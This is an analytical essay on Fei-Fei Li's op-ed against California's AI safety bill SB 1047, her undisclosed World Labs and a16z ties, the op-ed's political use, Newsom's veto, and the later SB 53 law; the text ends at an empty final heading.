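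Hashim and Lovely accused a16z of spreading two main falsehoods: that developers would have to prove their models could not possibly be misused, and that the shutdown rule would kill open-source AI. They were right that the first claim was false. On the shutdown rule, they quoted Wiener's claim that the bill had "never" required developers to be able to shut down derivatives outside their control, which was an overstatement because the spring versions were unclear. Neither a16z nor its general partner Martin Casado responded to the journalists' request for comment.

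Casado is the clearest link between the campaign and World Labs. Brice (2024), in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*, described him as "a particularly forceful voice" among the venture capitalists who opposed SB 1047. In September, Casado and his colleague Sarah Wang announced a16z's investment in World Labs. They wrote that the firm had known Li for nearly two decades, that she had advised it on AI many times, and that Casado had "taken up part-time residence in the World Labs offices". They did not say when he moved in, so he may not have been working there when Li wrote her article. But the relationship was much closer than one between a founder and a distant shareholder.

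After the veto, Casado seemed less keen on this public role. In December 2024 he said he was tired of venture capitalists leading the conversation about regulation.

### How the accusation developed

On 9 August, three days after Li's article, Hashim wrote in his newsletter, Transformer, that she had not disclosed a "significant conflict of interest". He cited the $100 million, named a16z as an investor, and said that a16z was leading the campaign against the bill. In the same issue, he noted that a post by Casado had made public a letter from Representative Lofgren opposing the bill, and suggested that a16z might have helped to write or distribute the letter.

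In a later article, he and Lovely went further, arguing that a16z's misleading claims were "laundered through other, more reputable people" and giving Li's argument about the kill switch as an example. They offered no evidence that a16z had asked her to make it.

After the veto, Lovely returned to the subject in Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024), blaming the outcome on a pressure campaign by the technology industry. In a passage reproduced on the reading-notes site Cabinets of Wisdom, Lovely complained that "nowhere in Fortune" or in the statements of the politicians who cited Li did anyone mention that she had founded a billion-dollar startup backed by a16z.

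He was right about her article, but Fortune had covered the startup in May. Its report on the veto, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024), mentioned World Labs and its $230 million in funding alongside Li's opposition, but not a16z. A later Fortune profile of Li mentioned a16z's investment and her article in the same paragraph. The bill had already been vetoed by then, so the information came too late to help readers judge her argument.

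### Whether Li should have told readers

Li does not appear to have answered the criticism publicly. Two defences are available to her, but neither is strong.

One defense of Li is that the press had already reported the investment, so she was not hiding it. But many Fortune readers would not have seen a July story in another publication, and a disclosure is meant to spare readers from having to investigate the author. The other defense is that World Labs had not yet announced itself, and startups often keep their investors private until they do. Li could still have written that she had founded a venture-backed AI company, without naming anyone.

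Li should have disclosed her role at World Labs. Readers of a prediction about how a law will affect AI companies would want to know that its author runs one, and that one of her investors is fighting the law. Li wrote on behalf of "little tech" and "budding coders and entrepreneurs", and she was an entrepreneur herself, although a well-funded one. Mentioning World Labs might have helped her case, since a founder knows something about how startups respond to legal risk.

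Disclosure mattered more because her article relied so heavily on her authority. Readers could check her description of the kill switch against the text of the bill, and her finances had no bearing on its accuracy. But they could not check her prediction that developers would "pull back and act defensively", so they had to rely on her judgment and impartiality.

Fortune shares the responsibility, because editors can ask contributors about their financial interests and decide what goes into an author's note. No public record shows whether Fortune asked Li. Its one-sentence note also left out her post at Stanford, so the magazine does not seem to have promoted her academic role while hiding her commercial one. Still, the note in effect presented her as an independent scientist. The next day, CalChamber's *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation* introduced her as a professor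 and the co-director of Stanford's institute. Both titles were accurate, but she was on partial leave from the university to build her company.

Her position at Radical Ventures was also relevant because the fund invested in AI companies. She openly asked for public computing money in the article, so readers could more easily see her interest in that funding, which could have benefited university laboratories like her own.

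### Whether World Labs would have gained from a veto

World Labs had little to gain directly from the bill's defeat, because the bill would have imposed a developer's duties on it only if it trained a covered model or heavily fine-tuned someone else's. At 2024 prices, its entire $230 million in funding would have paid for fewer than two training runs at the bill's threshold.

The company's first product also suggests that it was building smaller models. Marble turns text, images or video into three-dimensional worlds that users can explore. It became generally available on 12 November 2025, according to World Labs' *Research & Insights*. World Labs announced another $1 billion in funding three months later, so it probably developed Marble mostly with the first $230 million. A single covered model would have cost more than 40% of that.

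Cheap or free chips from an investor such as Nvidia could have let World Labs train a larger model. The bill priced computing power at average cloud rates, so even free chips would have counted at full value. But World Labs would have needed an enormous gift to reach the threshold. The company does not appear to have published how much computing power it used, so this is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

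By 2026, World Labs could have afforded a covered model. A more recent Fortune profile put its total funding at $1.23 billion and its reported valuation at $5 billion. In September, AMD agreed to buy the company for $8.2 billion (Oreskovic, 2026, *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*). AMD announced on 16 November that it had completed the purchase, and Li became its chief scientist (EconoTimes, 2026, *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team*). The company in which Li had a stake became very valuable, but nothing suggests that the veto caused this.

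Even if World Labs had trained a covered model, it could probably have complied more easily than a company like OpenAI, because a model that generates virtual rooms and landscapes is unlikely to help anyone make a virus or attack a power grid. World Labs would still have had to write a safety protocol and pay for audits, but these would have cost little compared with a training run above $100 million.

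The company's indirect interests are harder to measure. It might have wanted to build on open models that other developers would have withheld under the bill. It also needed to stay on good terms with a16z, which could decide whether to invest more. That would have given Li a strong reason not to support the bill publicly, but it is a weaker explanation for why she wrote against it, since she could have satisfied her investor well enough by saying nothing.

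a16z was telling Wiener that SB 1047 threatened the kind of startups the firm funded. Li may have believed this and thought her company had more to lose than it did. A mistaken belief about one's own interests can bias a person as much as a correct one, so the case for disclosure does not depend on whether the bill would have hurt World Labs.

### Whether money explains her opposition

Li's concern about academic computing long predated World Labs, so she did not invent it to please a16z. The Computer History Museum lists her as a member of the National AI Research Resource task force, a federal group that began work in 2021.

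However, in her earlier statements she asked for public money and did not object to safety rules for large models. Her earliest known public criticism of regulating models by size came in May 2024, after a16z had invested. The timing is not suspicious in itself, because she had little reason to discuss the subject before Wiener introduced his bill that February. But her record cannot show what she would have thought of SB 1047 if a different firm had funded her company.

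Other academics' opposition is better evidence. The University of California researchers who signed a statement against the bill also feared that it would harm open models. Some may have had ties to industry, but there is no sign that many held a stake in a company like World Labs. People without Li's financial interest could clearly reach her conclusion, so the interest is not needed to explain it. Russell Wald's opposition is weaker evidence because he worked with Li at HAI and she may have influenced him.

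The wording of her article shows some signs of a16z's influence. Li used the phrase "little tech", in quotation marks, a month after the firm published a political manifesto called *The Little Tech Agenda*. Both she and the firm also complained of an arbitrary threshold and a kill switch, though the shared use of "kill switch" is weak evidence because a state senate committee had used the term in April.

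The differences are larger. None of the seven objections that open a16z's letter was about universities, which were central to Li's article. The firm also wrote at length about perjury and the US Constitution, which Li didn't mention. If a16z had drafted the article for her, it would have been odd to leave out perjury, one of its best arguments.

The investment could also have influenced Li without her thinking about money. She knew people who were working full-time against the bill, and she probably heard their account more often than Wiener's. This could explain why she repeated the fear about downloaded models after the Assembly's staff had answered it, and it would fit Marcus's view that she was acting in good faith. But Li was an expert with strong opinions about open research, and she could have made the same mistake by reading an early version of the bill.

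### The interests of the bill's supporters

Fortune was more open about Bengio's reply to Li. His author biography says that Wiener's office "faciliated" [sic] the piece. This was political help rather than a financial interest, but readers had good reason to want to know that the bill's author had helped arrange a defence of it. More people would have seen the disclosure in the article itself.

Dan Hendrycks had a more direct financial conflict than Li. He ran the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation sponsored the bill, and he had advised Wiener on it. He had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests and secures AI systems. Opponents pointed out that a law requiring safety tests and audits could bring such a company more business. In July 2024 Hendrycks said he would give up his shares and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same.

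Giving up the shares removed his chance to profit from the law, though he had held them while the bill was moving through the legislature. Hashim and Lovely later cited his involvement as evidence that experts had helped to write the bill, without mentioning Gray Swan or the shares he had given up. Li could not easily have followed his example, because World Labs was her main work and she was its chief executive, but disclosing her interest in the company would have been a much smaller sacrifice.

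Geoffrey Hinton also invested in World Labs. Verdict and Silicon UK's *Pioneering Researcher Raises $230m For ‘Spatial’ AI Start-Up* both listed him among its individual investors in covering the September funding. Yet he had signed the professors' letter supporting SB 1047, which suggests that a stake in World Labs was not enough to turn someone against the bill. The comparison with Li is limited because neither report gives the size or date of his investment, and he did not run the company or work alongside Casado.

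Elon Musk also went against what his investments might suggest. He endorsed the bill, though he admitted it was a "tough call", Brice reported. a16z had invested in his company xAI, which was far more likely than World Labs to train a covered model. A cynic could say that Musk wanted to slow down his rivals, but could also have blamed self-interest if he had opposed the bill.

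## How the op-ed was used between August and the veto

The bill's opponents had been organising for months before Li's article appeared. On 8 May, a business coalition urged a Senate committee to reject the bill, in a letter published by the software industry association SIIA (2024). On the day Li's article came out, NVCA (2024), which represents venture capital firms, told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that the bill could "stifle innovation" and harm California's economy. These groups could now quote Li, a scientist whom Democrats admired and who appeared to have no stake in the outcome.

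### Lofgren's letter of 7 August

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener the day after Li's article and made several of the same points. She said the bill would hold a model's original developer liable for other people's misuse, and that it largely left out misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. She also thought it required kill switches, and said these would "decimate the ecosystems that spring up around AI models" because no entrepreneur would build on a system that its developer could turn off.

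However, the letter, which House Science Committee Democrats published, does not name Li in its text or footnotes. The footnotes cite a Stanford paper on open models, a federal report, a Google post about the research behind modern language models, and a news story about Meta. The letter came only one day after Fortune printed Li's article, so Lofgren's staff had probably drafted most of it already. Lofgren and Li were more likely drawing on arguments that the bill's opponents had been making all summer.

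Lofgren made a better argument about open models than Li did. She predicted that developers would stop publishing their models because of the threat of liability, and pointed out that Meta had recently withheld some advanced models from Europe because of the rules there.

Wiener replied to Lofgren on 11 August in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He told her that a developer had to be able to shut down a model only while the model was in its possession, so the duty ended once the developer had open-sourced it. He called the bill "clear" on this point. The July wording was less clear than he claimed, but his was the natural reading. Lofgren therefore had his correction before she and her colleagues wrote to Newsom.

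On 9 August, CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, quoted Li's warning that a kill switch would hold back students and researchers, then summarized Lofgren's letter.

### The House letter and Pelosi's statement

The Appropriations Committee approved the bill on 15 August, with amendments that narrowed developers' liability. The same day, eight of California's House Democrats, about a fifth of them, asked Newsom to veto it. Lofgren and Eshoo signed the letter, along with Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle story, reports that they admitted it was "somewhat unusual" for members of Congress to comment on state legislation. It also notes that Li had criticised the bill in her article and on stage at Stanford.

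The eight members of Congress drew more of their letter's wording from Lofgren than from Li, though Garrison Lovely wrote in Jacobin that the letter "prominently cited" Li's article. Lofgren had told Wiener that the bill seemed "heavily skewed" towards hypothetical existential risks "while largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks". Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* quotes almost the same sentence from the letter. It also quotes a passage closer to Li's article, in which the members called it "unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what end users do". The members also argued, as Li had not, that a developer might have to invade users' privacy to certify how they would use a model.

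Khanna had already issued his own statement on 13 August. According to the summary in Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*, he thought the bill would punish entrepreneurs without addressing legitimate concerns about AI.

Li's most prominent endorsement came from Pelosi on 16 August. In *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*, Pelosi (2024) called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". She cited Lofgren's concerns and the letter from the eight House members. Then, "to create a better path", she referred readers to Li, whom she called "California's top AI academic and researcher", and linked to Li's op-ed in Fortune.

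Pelosi cited Li's article as evidence against SB 1047 and presented Li as the person to consult about what should replace it. Newsom gave Li much the same role six weeks later. Pelosi's statement came a day after the committee had agreed to amend the bill, so the article she cited was about an outdated version.

Lofgren and Eshoo took more account of the changes. On 19 August they wrote to Robert Rivas, the speaker of the Assembly, and acknowledged that Wiener had made "great improvements", including a new requirement for public reporting. They did not mention Li, and they no longer mentioned a kill switch, possibly because Wiener's correction had persuaded them. They still opposed the bill, but now relied on the better argument that it would encourage developers to keep their most capable models closed.

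They attributed their view to the committee's own staff of scientists, engineers and lawyers, and to years of work on AI, including 15 hearings since 2019 that dealt largely with its risks. They thought testimony from one of those hearings, held in October 2023, contradicted many of the bill's assumptions. Wiener introduced the bill four months after that hearing. Lofgren's scepticism therefore seems to have begun well before Li's article, although Li, who had been Eshoo's guest at the State of the Union address in March, may have spoken to either of them privately.

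Lobbyists then cited the members of Congress, who, as elected Democrats, were at least as useful as a professor in appealing to a Democratic governor. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren's letter and Khanna's statement in its 22 August letter to Newsom, and NetChoice cited the letter from the eight House members in its own request for a veto.

### The votes of 28 and 29 August

The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. Some press reports differ from these official totals. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* put the Assembly vote at 41 to 16, while Astral Codex Ten gave 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. California legislators can add or change votes after the roll call if the outcome stays the same, which probably explains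 most of the discrepancy.

The bill had passed the legislature comfortably despite opposition from Li and the members of Congress. Opposition in the Senate had grown since May, when an earlier version passed 32 to 1, but the bill had kept nearly all of its support there. No evidence links any particular vote to Li's article.

The bill's fate now depended on Newsom. Overriding a veto would have required two-thirds of each house. The Senate had enough votes, but the Assembly was six short of the 54 needed, and the legislature had not overridden a veto in more than 40 years.

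Pelosi attacked the bill again on 29 August, when she told KQED that it was "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed". She also rejected a suggestion, first reported by Politico, that she opposed the bill because Wiener might one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress.

Opponents kept using the kill-switch argument after the legislature had removed the little basis for it. On 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies asked Newsom to veto the bill, partly because of "kill switches". It was still reasonable to cite Li's worries about academic research and about developers acting defensively, since these did not depend on the shutdown rule. On 18 September, Fortune (2024) still named her alongside OpenAI in its account of the "furious debate" over the bill.

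### What Newsom said in September

Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto the bill, which would become law if he did neither. He does not usually discuss pending legislation, but on 17 September he spoke about SB 1047 at a Salesforce conference in San Francisco. *California Governor’s desk overflows with AI bills* (Lazzaro, 2024) quotes his concern about the bill's "outsized impact" and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community".

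This remark is the closest Newsom is known to have come to Li's argument about open source. She had written that the bill would "chill California's AI ecosystem". But "chilling effect" is a stock phrase in American law and politics, and Mozilla, Ng, Lofgren and a16z had all warned publicly about the bill's effect on open source. Newsom's remark shows that he had heard the argument, but not whether he heard it from Li or someone else.

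Newsom also said he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, the distinction Lofgren had drawn in August. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he added, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). He had expressed the same concern before Li's article, at the San Francisco summit in May where he shared a stage with her. He said there that he did not want to "cede this space to other states or other countries", Courthouse News reported. Asked about Wiener's bill that month, he said legislators had to respond to calls for regulation without overdoing it, according to KQED.

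The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) described how Newsom listened backstage at the conference while two AI leaders, whom the newspaper did not name, argued for and against the bill. Newsom later said that decisions on bills like this could depend on "who the last person on the call was". He may have been joking, but if he meant it, Li's op-ed from early August would have mattered less than his conversations in late September.

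### How the veto message compares with Li's article

Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons for the veto in his message of 29 September. He thought the bill regulated models by their cost and computing power instead of their actual risk. He said it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He also wanted any law to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis", a study of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

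| Li's objection | Newsom's veto message |
|---|---|
| Original developers would be liable for misuse | No mention |
| A kill switch would devastate open-source development | No mention of open source or shutdowns |
| Academic research would suffer | Praise for the state's research institutions, but no mention of harm to them |
| The bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes | Praise for other bills on deepfakes, misinformation, privacy and jobs |
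| The size threshold was arbitrary | His main objection, but for a different reason |

Li and Newsom both objected to the bill's threshold, but for opposite reasons. Li thought it would eventually cover university models that should be left alone, while Newsom thought it would miss smaller, specialised models that might be "equally or even more dangerous" than large ones, and so give the public "a false sense of security". Taken literally, his objection implied a law that covered more developers, possibly including the startups and universities that Li wanted to protect.

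Newsom shared Li's general fear that the bill would harm innovation. He had also raised a concern about open source on 17 September, but he had dropped it by the time of the veto and never explained why. The final wording of the shutdown rule would have made a complaint about kill switches hard to defend, though he could still have argued that companies would publish fewer models.

Lofgren's letter is closer to Newsom's wording than Li's op-ed is. She had told Wiener that she supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Newsom used the same eight words to describe the work of the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body. Lofgren had called the science of AI safety "still in its infancy", and Newsom applied the phrase to AI itself. Both complained that the bill lacked an empirical basis. Politicians borrow phrases from many places, so the overlap does not prove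 that Newsom's staff worked from her letter, but it is better evidence of influence than any wording he shared with Li.

Even so, Newsom rejected one of Lofgren's central arguments, shared by Eshoo and OpenAI, that the matter should be left to the federal government. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did not act, and that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He was closer to Wiener than to Lofgren or Li on the need for a law against catastrophic risks.

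Newsom's objection that the bill left out small models was sensible, and the cheap but capable models that DeepSeek released over the following months gave it some support. But it was a weak reason for having no law at all, because a legislature can start with the largest models and add smaller ones later, whereas the veto left both uncovered. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone really opposed the bill for being too lenient on small models, since most critics had demanded assurances that it would leave small developers alone.

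The blog also considered a kinder interpretation, that Newsom wanted to regulate how people used AI instead of the models themselves. It gave the counterexample of al-Qaeda fine-tuning one of Meta's models for terrorism. A terrorist group would ignore a rule about high-risk uses that a hospital or a bank would probably follow.

Newsom also overstated the bill when he wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". Its main duties concerned whether a model could cause a critical harm. A company that used its largest model to draft emails would still have had to test it, because the model could do much more than that. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, replied on his blog, TheZvi, that most of the bill amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. That understates the audits and the ban on unreasonably risky releases, but it is a better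 description than Newsom's.

### Li's appointment and the reaction

Newsom named Li as an adviser on the same day. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) said she would "help lead" the state's effort to develop guardrails for generative AI. It also named Jennifer Chayes, the Berkeley dean who had appeared with Li and Newsom in May, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The three were to produce the kind of "trajectory analysis" Newsom had found missing from the bill.

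Li's statement in the announcement did not mention SB 1047. She said that governing AI well required scientific evidence about how to foster innovation and reduce risk, and that HAI looked forward to a "continued partnership" with the state. The governor's office also said it was building on the partnership that followed his 2023 executive order. The governor was therefore choosing someone who already worked with his administration, and he might have chosen her even without the op-ed. Li was one of the group's three leaders, though Brice described it as "led by" her.

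The bill's supporters were scornful. Lovely pointed out that Li's name was first on the list. Astral Codex Ten compared Newsom's promise of better regulation to O. J. Simpson's vow to find the real killer. Their suspicion was understandable, because Newsom had asked a prominent opponent of the bill to help design its replacement and had not named Bengio, Hinton or any of the bill's other leading academic supporters. But it was premature, because the group had not yet begun its work.

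Other supporters were angry at Newsom and the technology industry. The bill's three sponsors called the veto "a setback for responsible AI development" in their joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Teri Olle, who directed one of the sponsors, blamed the power of the "deep pocketed tech industry". Consumer Watchdog complained in *Newsom Touts Regulating Tech While Vetoing Bills Actually Regulating It* that Newsom had listened to "the Metas, Googles, and OpenAIs of the world". Wiener said that after the veto, companies building extremely powerful technology faced no binding restrictions from US policymakers.

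Opponents mostly celebrated the veto. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren commended Newsom and repeated that AI rules should rest on empirical data. Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of a16z, thanked him for choosing economic growth over "safetyism" and "doomerism". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation instead asked the House members to pass federal versions of the provisions they had said they liked, such as whistleblower protection, according to MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*.

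### How much Li influenced the veto

In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, Ng (2024), one of the bill's leading opponents, thanked "Fei-Fei Li and Stanford's HAI, who connected with politicians", among the people he called instrumental in defeating it. He may have meant Li's colleague Russell Wald when he mentioned HAI. Ng's remark suggests that Li, or people close to her, did more than publish an article. But he was thanking allies after a victory, and he also named Casado, LeCun, Andreessen and several others.

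Pelosi's endorsement is firmer evidence because she named Li and linked to the article. It shows that a very senior Democrat found Li useful in arguing against the bill to other Democrats. Li may not have changed Pelosi's mind, though, since Pelosi cited Lofgren first and may already have opposed the bill.

Newsom was also under pressure from companies with far more money than Li. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). OpenAI's objection seems to have had little to do with hers. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), Senator Scott Wiener's office said the company had criticised no specific provision and had argued for federal action. The Los Angeles Times reported that Meta and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in Sacramento in the first half of 2024, on this bill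 and dozens of other policies.

Investors had more personal access to Newsom. Astral Codex Ten, citing anonymous supporters of the bill, said that the investor Ron Conway had apparently lobbied against it, and named Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan as other influential opponents. Conway was one of several technology investors and executives who had each given more than $100,000 to help Newsom defeat a recall campaign in 2021. But donations alone do not explain Newsom's decisions. In the same month as the veto, he signed a bill to limit addictive social media feeds for children, despite opposition from trade groups representing Meta and Google.

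Newsom would probably have vetoed SB 1047 even if Li had written nothing. He was already worried about losing California's lead in AI, and he would still have heard from Lofgren, OpenAI, Google, Meta and his own donors. Li made the decision easier to defend. Her support let him present the veto as a disagreement among scientists about how to regulate AI, and appointing her let him promise that regulation was still coming.

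There is no public evidence that Newsom read the article, or that he and Li discussed the bill between its publication and the veto. It is also not known when he asked her to advise the state. She may have had a chance to influence him directly if he asked before deciding on the bill, but otherwise the appointment shows only that he trusted her. Her appearance with him in May could have mattered more than anything she published, because she criticised size-based regulation in front of him and he later made that objection central to his veto.

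## How the law California passed in 2025 compares with Li's objections

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Wiener wrote both bills, and both deal with catastrophic risks from the largest models. Comparing them shows that California could meet some of Li's objections by changing a clause, while others would apply to almost any law on the subject.

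SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's final text defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. Large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, reduce those risks and protect unreleased weights. They decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. When they release a model, they must also summarise their assessments of its risks.

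| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Size test | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Releasing a model | Forbidden if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, with disclosure |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Not required, but large developers must describe their use of outside assessors |
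| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Largest penalty for a developer | 10% of the model's computing cost, or 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

### Shutdown and liability

SB 53 dropped the shutdown rule for both developers and operators of computing clusters, so Li's second objection does not apply to it. The law firm Steptoe's note *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* lists the "kill switch" and third-party audits among the earlier proposals that the law left out.

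Li's first objection, about liability for other people's misuse, applies very little to the 2025 law. The law creates no new liability for harms caused by AI, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. The attorney general can seek a penalty only if a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework.

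In the earlier example, attackers use a model's instructions to disable a power grid, causing $800 million of damage. SB 1047 would have let the state sue a careless developer for that. Under SB 53, the attack would not count as a catastrophic risk, because the damage is below the law's $1 billion minimum and because cyberattacks count only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

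The law still requires large developers to consider misuse. It has no exemption for open-weight models, and it defines releasing a model to include letting others modify or copy it. A company like Meta must therefore explain how it weighs the risks of publishing weights, though it may publish them whatever it finds. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wanted the law to state that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. Their letter appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The final text contains no such statement. Their concern is the better version of Li's argument about liability, and it still applies to this law. But it matters much less because the law does not penalize a company for the harm itself and requires it to report an incident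 only after discovering it.

### The size threshold

SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and removed the $100 million condition. This makes the test stricter as computing gets cheaper, because SB 53 covers models above the threshold that cost less than $100 million to train, which SB 1047 would have exempted.

The law requires less of smaller developers, those with revenue below $500 million. They must publish basic facts about each frontier model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

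In 2024, the Chamber had publicised Li's warning about "little tech". In September 2025, however, the Chamber and its allies complained that SB 53 exempted small companies from its main duties, even though DeepSeek had shown that such companies could build powerful and potentially risky models. They said this complaint was consistent with their position on SB 1047, but it is hard to reconcile with Li's.

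### Universities and startups

Startups that adapt other people's models are less likely to be regulated under SB 53 than they would have been under SB 1047. On the natural reading of SB 53's definitions, fine-tuning makes a company a frontier developer only if the company itself uses more than 10^26 operations. SB 1047's threshold for fine-tuning was less than a third of that.

The law's revenue test has no exception for nonprofits or research, and Stanford takes in billions of dollars a year. If Stanford trained a frontier model, it would apparently be a large frontier developer with the same duties as Google, while a startup with $400 million in revenue would not. Its duties would still be lighter than under SB 1047. It would have to explain how it manages the risks of internal use and send the state summaries of its assessments, but it would not have to complete safety checks before using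 the model.

The 2025 law also keeps the CalCompute cluster, again only if the state funds it. The consortium must deliver its plan by 1 January 2027 and then dissolves. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection justified the cluster by noting that academic institutions lack the computing power to do research on the scale of large developers, a point Li had made for years.

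The committee listed the University of California among SB 53's supporters, which suggests that a major research university did not see a disclosure law as a "death knell". This does not show that the researchers from its campuses who opposed SB 1047 changed their minds, because they had signed as individuals. Clark Barrett, who co-directs Stanford's Center for AI Safety, called SB 53 "a positive step".

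### Bias and deepfakes

Like SB 1047, SB 53 does not regulate bias or deepfakes. Li nevertheless welcomed SB 53. She may have come to accept that a law can deal with catastrophes alone, or the omission may never have been her main reason for opposing SB 1047.

### The report Li co-led

The advisory group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out in June 2025, after SB 1047 was vetoed and before the 2025 law passed. It took no position on any bill. Li put her name to the report, but she was one of three co-leads and not a lead writer, so it is weaker evidence of her personal views than the op-ed.

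The report partly supported Li's complaint about thresholds. It advised against relying on training compute alone, which reveals little about how people will use a model, and suggested using it as an easy first filter to find developers who need closer scrutiny. But it called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", whereas Li had treated an arbitrary threshold as a reason to reject the bill. It warned against sorting developers by ordinary measures of company size, because small firms can build risky models. SB 53 uses both training compute and company size, though combining them excludes large companies that are only experimenting with AI.

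The report mainly recommended more transparency and more outside evaluation. It cited an index on which major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks. It called third-party assessment "essential" because developers cannot fully understand their models' risks on their own, and because the public needs assessors with no commercial ties to those developers. It also recommended legal protection for independent researchers, because companies' terms of service often forbid their testing. SB 53 did not include this protection, which would have helped academics more directly than anything in Li's op-ed.

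The largest difference from the op-ed is on catastrophic risk, which Li had not mentioned. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that evidence of models helping novices with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had grown since the veto, and even since their own draft in March. They agreed with many of SB 1047's academic critics that methods for testing models were immature, but did not conclude that the state should wait. They argued that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. Bengio and Lessig, who had signed the professors' letter supporting SB 1047, were among the draft's reviewers.

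The report gave less attention to Li's own priorities. It described the value of open-weight models to research and their greater risk of misuse, but treated the wider question of how to govern them as outside its scope. It also treated public funding for academic computing, her main proposal in 2024, as outside its scope.

### What Li has said since the veto

Li does not appear to have discussed SB 1047 publicly since Newsom vetoed it. Two weeks after the veto, she spoke on a panel about ethical AI at a Fortune conference. Brice (2024), in *‘Godmother of AI’ wants everyone to have a place*, did not mention the bill, but reported that Li called much of the talk about AI "so hyperbolic" and wanted everyone who cared to have a role in research, governance or adoption.

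Li's clearest comment on SB 53 is a joint statement with her co-leads, Cuéllar and Chayes, which the Office of the Governor of California (2025) published when Newsom signed the bill. They said the law "moves us towards" the "trust but verify" principles in their report. They also wanted policy to keep emphasising scientific review and American leadership in the technology. Their approval is measured, and they do not explain why this law was acceptable when the earlier one was not.

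In September 2026, Li went further on verification. According to the Chinese news site TMTPost, she said companies building increasingly powerful systems should not be solely responsible for evaluating their safety. In her view, a company's own researchers can measure a model's safety, but their work does not replace broader standards from government, industry and universities. This is close to Bengio's 2024 complaint about companies grading their own homework. It does not contradict the op-ed, in which she never objected to outside audits, but it points to a weakness in SB 53.

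### The law's first year

There is little evidence so far of SB 53's effects. In February 2026, Wiener said it was too soon to judge the law, which had been in force for about a month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The state's first summaries of safety incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until 2027. The summaries do not have to cover what Li cared about most, such as how many capable models companies publish, what university laboratories can study, or whether startups avoid California.

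Even good figures on those questions could not settle the dispute over SB 1047. If companies keep publishing open-weight models, that will show they can do so under disclosure rules, but not how they would have responded to a ban on unreasonably risky releases or to penalties when a careless release led to harm. If they publish fewer, SB 53 is unlikely to be the cause, because it does not forbid any release and companies have other reasons to withhold weights. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025, before SB 53 passed, that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open source. President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which discourages states from regulating AI, may have led some companies to doubt that the law would last.

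### A better law, or a weaker one

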